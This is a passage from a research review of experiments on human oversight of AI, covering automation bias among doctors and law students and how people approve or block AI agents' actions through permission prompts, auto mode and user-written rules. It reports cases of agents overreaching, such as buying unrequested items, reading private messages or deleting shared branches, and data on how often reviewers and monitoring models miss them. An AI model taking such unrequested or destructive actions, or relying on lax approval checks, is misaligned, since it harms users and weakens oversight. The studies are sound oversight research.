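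*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a system gets worse while people are using it. The researchers recruited 48 participants, whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI that the researchers said had been 96% accurate in testing. It was actually right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. As a further sign that something was wrong, the sound and the picture in the last ten came from different recordings.

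Participants' accuracy with AI advice fell from 81% in the first of four blocks of ten diagnoses to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so 58% is also the catch rate for that block. Half of the participants had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the accuracy of these unaided answers did not significantly decline. With advice, participants did worse than the AI in the first block. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than participants did unaided, so bad advice was pulling people away from diagnoses they could have got right.

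Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. The decline should have been easy to see by the end, because a doctor who was right about 80% of heart sounds, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with it on about a quarter of the first ten recordings and on eight of the last ten. Yet average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03. Participants also became less confident in their own diagnoses, and in the group that answered first, this confidence fell sooner than trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues cautiously suggest that these doctors questioned their own judgment when they should have questioned the system.

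The design doesn't show how doctors would handle a fault in a hospital, where it might be subtler or come and go, and where they would have a patient to examine instead of just a recording. The effects of the falling reliability and the mismatched pictures are also hard to separate because the blocks always came in the same order.

#### Planted errors and what they prove

Training in AI may not protect people from its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unchanged, while the other received a set in which the researchers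 had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

The group with unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group whose recommendations contained errors in three cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged recommendations and 76.1% in the group given errors. Reading the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups chose to, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

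Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reasonably object that the trial shows the effect of false information, not automation bias. The trial compared wrong recommendations with right ones and had no group that worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from the right recommendations helping doctors. It also had no group that received the same wrong suggestions from a colleague or a textbook. If those had misled doctors just as much, a special deference to machines would be a poor explanation.

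The patient gets the wrong diagnosis whether or not the objection is right, but the objection affects the choice of remedy. A hospital could respond to automation bias by warning doctors not to defer to the AI, but if any plausible falsehood would have misled them, they need a separate source to check the AI's answers against.

### Law students checking default judgments

Reviewers did much better when the AI told them where to look. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, an American court can decide for the plaintiff by default. In California, a company that has bought someone's debt must meet a list of requirements to win this way. For example, it must have sued within four years of the last payment and have evidence of each sale of the debt. Checking that a request for default judgment meets these requirements is a compliance confirmation.

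*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for this task, built with judges and attorneys from the Superior Court of Los Angeles. For each requirement, the assistant gives a verdict and a short explanation with quotes or tables from the case file, which averages about 55 pages. The software discards any quote it can't find in the original documents.

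The researchers tested the assistant on 66 law students, who received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The students did half of the reviews with the assistant and half without it. With the assistant, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, a relative gain of 6.0%, and took 25.9% less time. They sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes.

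| Defect | Reviews of cases with it | Defective cases rejected, without AI → with AI | Valid cases accepted, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent a judgment | 11 | 73% → 82% | 82% → 91% |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 61% → 94% | 93% → 91% |
| Plaintiff could amend | 44 | 86% → 89% | 69% → 82% |

The catch rates are based on few defects. The improvement from 73% to 82% on the most serious ones means that nine out of eleven were caught instead of eight. The evidence that students raised fewer false alarms with the assistant is stronger, because most of the cases were valid. When students rejected a case over the date of the last payment, they were right 57% of the time with the assistant and 41% without it.

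The students with the assistant were also one to three points more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. Worledge and colleagues did not show that this gain was statistically significant, but Vaccaro and colleagues usually found a loss when the AI was stronger than the person. The citations probably help, since the largest time savings, about a third, came on requirements that would otherwise mean searching the file for a fact.

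The study also shows how much a court might gain without AI. Los Angeles court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, but the court had rejected none for such defects. Students without AI who had training, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case rejected eight of their eleven defective cases. But spending six more minutes on each of up to 30,000 requests a year would take 3,000 hours, which helps explain the court's interest in software. Nobody has yet tested whether attorneys with only four minutes per case would open the citations.

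### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may never form her own. One proposed remedy, cognitive forcing, makes people think through a case before they can rely on the AI, usually by asking them to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The clerk would work out the amount from the supplier's documents before seeing the agent's figure.

Half of the participants in the heart-sound experiment classified each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Schlicker and colleagues had expected them to catch more of the AI's errors than participants who saw the AI's answer first, but they did no better overall. In the last block, when all the advice was wrong, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group. With only 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, this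 doesn't establish that judging first does harm.

Other experiments, which withheld the AI's advice until people had engaged with the task, had mixed results. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026), trainee teachers who judged a classroom scenario first were less likely to repeat a misleading recommendation. Almost all of their advantage came on scenarios where the AI was wrong. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), participants had to engage with the task before any advice appeared, and in some versions had to ask for it. None significantly improved overall performance. People who asked for advice were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. People who didn't ask avoided some of the AI's errors but also missed some of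 its right answers.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether 70 doctors in the United States did better seeing a customized GPT-4's analysis before or after giving their own. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. With conventional resources alone, doctors scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to the patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9 points better. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial mainly measured how well doctors used good advice.

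It also found that the doctor's answer could influence the AI's. When the doctor went first, the AI received the doctor's answer before producing its own. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor could easily mistake this overlap for confirmation. Software can avoid the problem by generating and storing the AI's answer before the AI receives the doctor's.

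These results are easier to reconcile if judging first mainly makes people keep their own answer, which helps when the AI is wrong but hurts when it is right. The doctors in the seven clinical data sets all judged first. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their diagnosis between 64% and 91% of the time. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they rejected its answer more than half the time in five of the seven sets.

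Cognitive forcing therefore makes most sense where the AI is often wrong or where a missed error would have serious consequences. It takes time, because the clerk would again have to match every invoice by hand. But she would stay in practice, which Schlicker and colleagues mention as a possible benefit even if accuracy doesn't improve.

### Combining independent judgments

If people are poor at deciding when to take advice, a company can avoid asking them to. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person who hasn't seen either answer breaks the tie.

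Let p be each person's accuracy and a the AI's, and suppose that their errors are independent. The final answer is then right with probability

pa + p²(1 − a) + p(1 − p)a

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where both people are right and the AI is wrong, and the third covers cases where the AI and the tiebreaker are right and the first person is wrong. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, the final answer is right 92.8% of the time, which is better than either alone. The company would need a tiebreaker in 26% of cases.

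With a very accurate AI, the method makes things worse. Two people can overrule the AI, so the method beats the AI alone only if they are more likely to be right when they agree than it is. In terms of odds, this requires

(p/(1 − p))² > a/(1 − a)

Two people who are each right 80% of the time have combined odds of 16 to 1, so they would reduce the accuracy of any AI that is right more than about 94% of the time. To improve on the invoice agent that gets 96% of entries right, each clerk would have to match more than 83% of invoices correctly by hand. For the agent that gets 99.6% right, the figure is 94%.

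Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on ten existing data sets, with tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and recognising faked videos. They simulated it by pairing people who had judged the same cases unaided. In all ten data sets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 points overall. Between a fifth and a half of cases needed a tiebreaker.

The tiebreaker method was more accurate than advice only on cases where the AI was right. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it 34% of the time, whereas tiebreakers sided with the AI's right answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and disagreed with the first person, tiebreakers rejected its answer 47% of the time, whereas people who received wrong advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time. On cases the AI got wrong, the tiebreaker method was about 12 percentage points less accurate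 than advice. It was still more accurate on average because the AI was right on 77% of cases.

Here, the aim of raising average accuracy conflicts with the aim of catching the AI's mistakes. A publisher that sorts thousands of reviews into positive and negative might reasonably want the highest average accuracy, but a hospital that keeps people in the process to catch the AI's mistakes would catch fewer of them with this procedure. Also, nobody rechecks a case that the first person and the AI both got wrong in the same way.

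### What to put on the reviewer's screen

Another approach changes the information shown with the AI's answer. The 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was an average from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who didn't see this information (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

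The title calls these cues nudges, but the traffic light also gave the doctors new information about how three other models judged the recommendation. Some of the gain may have come from doctors following those models instead of examining the case more closely. The trial didn't test the two cues separately. Other models may also spot errors inserted by a researcher more easily than ChatGPT's own errors, which they might share. An organisation that adopted the traffic light would need to know how often it shows green when ChatGPT has made a real mistake.

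Showing people the AI's two most likely answers is meant to stop them from treating the first as settled. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with members of the public on questions where GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had low confidence. When people saw both answers with a short explanation of each, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question on the 122-question test.

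Most of the improvement came from people adopting right answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong. Xu and colleagues observed that people anchored on the first candidate and discounted the second, even when the second was right. A clerk choosing between 4,180 and 1,480 might do the same if the software always listed the agent's top-ranked figure first.

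The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of all the questions, so sending exactly those questions to people would have raised accuracy from 68.9% to about 78%. In practice, sending people the questions the model was unsure about raised accuracy to 69.3%, because the model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

A team at Google DeepMind had more success by withholding the AI's verdict from human raters. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked people to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of the human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human ratings for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised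 overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave raters different parts of the fact-checker's work. When raters saw its reasoning and verdicts, they did better where it was right and worse where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. When they saw only search results and quotations from websites, they improved from 71% to 79% where the fact-checker was right and did no worse where it was wrong. Giving raters this help on the difficult sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. The result fits that of the law students, who could also check the evidence themselves, although they saw verdicts too.

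In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the accuracy of individual unaided ratings on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped, and the version with verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate than they were unaided. A company that tests a review screen on new staff should test it again once those staff know the job.

### Why the results differ

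The task probably matters most. A law student who doubts a date can check it in the case file, but a doctor who doubts an AI's interpretation of a heart sound can only listen again. The clerk is more like the student when she checks an amount, and more like the doctor when an invoice has no order.

Skill also matters, though its effect is hard to isolate because the tasks differ between studies. In the mammogram study, very experienced radiologists rejected wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still accepted them more than half the time. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) reports that a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations they saw. It contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI. The dermatologists were specialists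 looking at skin images, while the nurses were reading short descriptions of primary care cases.

Researchers also choose how often the AI is wrong. In the two trials with planted errors, half the cases had a bad recommendation. A remedy that makes people more sceptical will look better in such a trial than at work, where errors are rarer and most of the extra answers people reject would be right.

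People who see the AI's answer before making their own judgment are more at risk of adopting its errors, while those who judge first are more at risk of sticking with their own wrong answers. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy can therefore show no effect of timing even if one kind of mistake has replaced the other.

Few experiments give people the chance to learn when the AI is reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session with no practice, and did not tell participants whether they had been right. The median number of cases was 30. Ten of the 74 included this feedback. When the AI explained its answers, the person and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone if people got feedback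 (effect size 0.30), and worse if they didn't (−0.31). No study had directly compared groups with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain this result.

Feedback doesn't always help people catch wrong answers either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which an AI wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those who were highly sensitive to a treatment and those who were not. Physicians gave the treatment to one patient after another and saw results showing that the two groups responded equally well, but they still struggled to learn that the classification was wrong.

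### What a short session can't show

A session with 30 cases is too short to measure how people deal with rare errors. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time, there is a 74% chance that 30 of its answers include no errors. To give each radiologist 12 wrong suggestions at that rate, Dratsch and colleagues would have needed 1,200 mammograms per person instead of 40. Researchers therefore have to raise the error rate. But people miss rare things more often than common ones, so these experiments may overstate how many errors people would catch from an AI that seldom fails.

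Other features of laboratory experiments could make their catch rates lower than those in real work. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) found that participants became much less accurate at judging whether two photographs showed the same person when the AI gave wrong advice. It notes that mistakes had no consequences in these experiments, so participants had little reason to scrutinise the advice. A border officer or an accounts clerk could get into trouble for accepting wrong advice. Professionals can also ask a colleague, examine the patient or call the supplier, while most participants have to decide from what is on the screen.

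An experiment that lasts an afternoon is also too short to show whether skills fade. The radiologists and doctors in these experiments had mostly learned to make diagnoses without AI, and researchers measured the harm from bad advice against their unaided accuracy. A doctor who has worked with an accurate system since medical school might be less accurate without it. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and regularly test them without the AI.

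## Experiments on authorizing an agent's actions

The doctors and law students in those experiments judged whether an answer was right, but someone who authorizes an agent's actions has to judge whether an action is safe and whether the user wants it, often in the middle of other work. In three experiments published between August and November 2026, people stopped from 14% to 76% of the actions they should have stopped.

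### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

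Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Users reject 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use, which is close to that 5%, so after 50 prompts the testers may barely have distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but the two figures come from different testers, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show that command. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had answered 50 prompts by then may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers blocked, so readers can't calculate the testers' sensitivity from the published figures.

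### What the testers added to the automated check

Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second model reviews an agent's actions. The second model blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic published the result when it made auto mode the default for most subscribers, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. The company also reported that the model blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked six that the model allowed. The other two numbers in the table can be calculated from these.

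| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the model could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the model alone.

The testers blocked 13.6% of commands overall. If they and the model had missed commands independently, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that the model allowed. They blocked six, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that the model blocked. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01). The most likely reason is that some commands looked harmless, so both the testers and the model missed them.

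If the testers' decision had been final, even over the model's blocks, only 143 commands would have been stopped, because they approved 800 of the 937 that the model blocked. Auto mode does sometimes leave the decision to the user. After a block, Claude may ask the user for approval, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. A user who knows that the model has blocked a command would probably be more careful than a tester who saw a seemingly routine prompt. But in the next experiment, people often approved actions that a model had referred to them.

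### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Every prompt described the action in plain words.

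Each participant used one of three designs. The first group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model had decided in advance which actions could run automatically and which needed a person's approval. It referred ten actions for approval, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group began by writing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each type of action, they chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask first, or must never do it.

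| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach that went through | Average time deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves each action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 40.3% | 142 seconds |
| Model refers some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 46.1% | 120 seconds |
| Person writes rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% | 129 seconds |

People who approved each action stopped about 60% of the overreach and wrongly denied about 6% of the required actions. Almost a third of the overreach they allowed was a single action, calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people approved. Yan classed the call as overreach because the task didn't include it, though many travellers would welcome it. People allowed the other six overreaching actions 32% of the time.

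In the second design, the model found every case of overreach, and participants knew that it would refer uncertain cases to them. They still approved 46% of the overreaching actions. A check that identifies every bad action gives limited protection if the reviewer then approves many of them.

Participants who wrote their own rules had the least protection. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, though it may feel cautious. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133 when the assistant asked. In 56 cases, the assistant asked to do something that the participant had said before the simulation it should never do on its own, and participants approved 24 of those requests.

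The approval rate in this group may be high partly because stricter people were left out of some comparisons. Someone who had chosen "never" for private information, for example, was not asked about private messages. This can't explain why more overreach went through overall, because that figure includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone, without random assignment, but the gap was similar among participants recruited earlier. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from approving each action was still reliable, but the difference from the model's referrals was not.

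The four categories may have been too broad for people to commit to a blanket rule. "Never spend money" would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the airport ride that the user had asked for. For private information, "never" would have stopped two cases of overreach without blocking anything useful. Yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask", perhaps because they couldn't know when they wrote the rule that "never" would block nothing useful.

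In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) let 16 users of AI agents give a tool standing permission within certain limits, such as reading files in one project. The participants chose a standing permission in 46% of their decisions, compared with 13% when the only standing option covered everything the tool could do. The software asked again whenever the agent went beyond the limits. That should make standing permissions safer, but it still depends on the person refusing when the agent overreaches, and Yan's participants approved two-thirds of the overreach that their "ask" rules sent back to them.

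### Why people stopped 60% in one study and 14% in the other

People caught the commands in Anthropic's study less often than the overreach in Yan's, even though the commands were clearly dangerous and some of the overreach was merely unrequested, such as $12 of travel insurance. Several differences between the studies could explain this, but no experiment has tested them separately.

Bad actions were much rarer in Anthropic's study, with one per session compared with seven in 18 in Yan's, and people tend to miss errors more often when they are rare. If rarity reduced people's willingness to reject actions as much as it reduced willingness to report targets in Jeremy Wolfe's search experiments, a catch rate of 60% would fall to about 24%. Rarity could therefore account for much of the gap, though this estimate uses a figure from people searching images.

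The prompts also differed. Yan's participants read sentences such as "Read your private messages", while Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that prompts showing a command but not its effect on the user's files were a factor in 31 of 290 reports. One of its examples, "python3 setup.py", looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

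Results from a browser game suggest that technical wording alone wouldn't produce a catch rate as low as 14%. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes over 40,000 plays in which people approved or denied a programming agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the game warned players to look for them. The average player caught two-thirds of the threats. Players caught 88% of obviously destructive commands but only 65% of those that went beyond the task, for instance by reading stored passwords. They approved the hardest command, "npm run analyze", 65% of the time, even though the log above the prompt showed that it would send data to an outside server.

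The players were better at catching threats partly because they rejected commands readily, blocking a harmless command to clear out a build folder 45% of the time. They also chose to play a game about spotting threats, which may have attracted people interested in security. Still, their results show that people can recognise many dangerous commands if they expect them and see them often.

The players and Yan's participants only had to judge actions. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant". Anthropic's testers thought they were taking part in a coding study, and the prompts interrupted that work. This difference could matter as much as rarity. The testers were closer to the position of someone who uses an agent to get a job done, such as finishing a program. A clerk whose only task is to release payments is more like Yan's participants.

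Practice within the session explains little of the gap, because the testers caught only 17% even early on. Habits from earlier work could explain more, because a regular user of programming agents may have approved thousands of harmless commands before joining a study, whereas Yan's participants came from outside the software industry. Neither study reports comparing new and experienced users.

Anthropic calls its testers "professional testers", and a chart caption reproduced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), a blog post about the announcement, calls them "paid developers". Their expertise should have helped them, but skill at reviewing code may not carry over to approving actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code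 still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. They may use agents more, and so hear about more incidents and answer more prompts. The survey relies on self-reports, and nobody has given developers and other people the same prompts to compare them.

### Prompts that describe the consequence

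A better approval prompt might help, whatever the cause. Hossain and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces to judge 12 requests from an agent that handled email and calendars, documents, or purchasing. Six requests were harmless. The other six violated the user's instructions, some only because of what the agent had done several steps earlier.

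The first interface gave a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done, in order. The last contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and showed their combined effect above the buttons. For the invoice report described earlier, it showed that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and would go to the auditor. It didn't label this a violation, so the participant still had to compare it with the instruction to send only totals.

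| Interface | Violations approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People also approved fewer harmless requests as the interfaces gave them more information, so some of the improvement could come from people being more willing to reject any request. But they also got better at telling violations from harmless requests. The rates in the table correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.3 with the short description and 1.8 with the consequence stated.

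Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. Stating the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by another 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% credible interval ranged from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. With only 20 people per interface, we can't conclude from the study that the statement helped. A company that can't build software to write these statements could still get much of the benefit by showing the user's instructions and the agent's history.

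The extra information takes time to read. If the accounts clerk released 60 payments at these speeds, she would need about 16 minutes with short descriptions and 33 with consequences. The extra reading might not help with the hardest cases. Where a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants approved seven of 30 both with the plain log and with the consequence stated. The supplier fraud that began with a changed phone number is a chain of this kind, and the clerk might not recognize it from one sentence above the "release" button.

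The statements in the experiment were also always correct. In a separate test, the monitoring software that would have to produce them flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported too little evidence on six. Hossain and colleagues call for a test of whether people notice a wrong or incomplete statement. Other research suggests they might not. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how people look for errors in an agent's work. The researchers' new display made people more confident, especially when they were wrong.

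Half of the requests in the approval study were violations, which no company would tolerate from a working agent. If only one request in 1,000 were a violation, and people refused violations and harmless requests at the same rates as with the last interface, they would refuse nearly 190 harmless requests for every violation they stopped. Users would probably not put up with that for long, and if they began to refuse less often, they would also stop fewer violations.

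### Simulated stakes and planted actions

Anthropic's testers could not damage anything of their own, so a tester who realised this might reasonably have approved a command she would refuse on her own laptop. Yan's participants were spending imaginary money, and some of the 11 people in the first group who bought the lounge pass might have thought harder about spending a real $25. But people who know that somebody is evaluating them may pay more attention than usual. Catch rates in real work could therefore be higher or lower than in these studies.

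Planted commands may also be easier to recognise than the harmful actions that agents take on their own. In its earlier article on how it built auto mode, Anthropic writes that an overeager agent's actions tend to look like reasonable problem-solving taken too far. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program), and the agent deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. An early version of the model that reviews actions missed 17% of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had given permission.

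The person who gave the instruction has an advantage because she knows what she meant by "clean up". The experiments gave people little chance to use that knowledge. The command Anthropic planted was dangerous whatever the tester wanted, and Yan's participants judged actions against scripted wishes. A person working on her own files might therefore add more to an automated check than six commands in 1,053. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

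Testing this would require real harmful actions, and any collection of them is likely to be incomplete. Anthropic took its 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or the company had flagged it afterwards, so they would not include an action that the employee approved and nobody questioned later.

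## What users of AI agents do and say: usage records, incident reports and interviews

Records of ordinary use cover real actions on real files, which the experiments could only imitate. Software companies can count how often people refuse an agent's requests, and researchers can collect reports of damage. But nobody knows how many of the recorded requests people should have refused, so researchers can't calculate a catch rate from these records.

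### Approved prompts and rejected plans

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. The company had earlier reported a figure of 93%. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, a careful user would approve most of them too. Suppose one in every 1,000 prompts is for a dangerous command. One user reads every prompt and refuses the dangerous command, along with 29 harmless ones because she would rather do those things differently. Another refuses 30 at random without reading any. Both approve 97%, but the first stops every dangerous command and the second stops 3% of them.

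When dangerous commands are this rare, the approval rate is almost no evidence of what share of them users catch. If users went from catching none to catching all of them, the approval rate would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point. The experiment in which 1,053 testers stopped 14% of planted commands is much better evidence of inattention, because Anthropic knew which command each tester should have refused.

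The rejected plans show that users don't approve everything they see, but rejecting a plan is often a way of asking for changes. A user who sends a plan back twice and accepts the third version has rejected two plans out of three. She also reads the plan before the work starts, when she still remembers what she wanted, whereas a request to approve a command may interrupt her while she is doing something else. The gap between 39% and 3% fits the idea that people think harder about plans, but it doesn't show how many more commands an attentive user would refuse.

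### Users who stop being asked

The 97% also leaves out every action that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command. Another 43% allow a whole programming language, such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere. If these are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent one of these broad permissions.

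A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Some of these users may be taking little risk, since a programmer who runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it, can reasonably let it work without interruption. Anthropic's figures don't separate these users from those who switch off the prompts on a laptop that holds passwords and family photographs.

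Experience seems to change how people supervise agents. An Anthropic analysis, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that experienced users approve everything automatically in more of their sessions than new users do. They also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work it does before handing back to the user) compared with 5% for new users.

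In Baum and Laux's terms, these users have moved from being a gate to being a switch. A user who approves each action can refuse at the prompt, so she has less need to interrupt. Once she lets the agent run, interrupting is her main way to stop it. The higher interruption rate is therefore a sign that at least some experienced users are still watching what the agent does.

The increase in interruptions is weaker evidence that experienced users watch closely. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Turns may also get longer when the agent doesn't have to wait for approval, so interruptions could become more common per turn but rarer per action. If a new user's turn contained four actions and an experienced user's contained ten, the new user would interrupt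 once in 80 actions and the experienced user once in 111. People also interrupt when nothing is wrong, to add a detail or because they have changed their minds.

Anthropic interprets the gradual shift towards automatic approval as a sign of growing trust. It adds that Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time, so some people may have wanted it to act more independently from the start and only changed the setting later. People who disliked working this way may also have stopped using the product before they became experienced.

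### Harm in flagged sessions

To find out whether manual approval prevents harm, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

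Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that caused harm of level 7 or above, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions. Manual approval also had a higher rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

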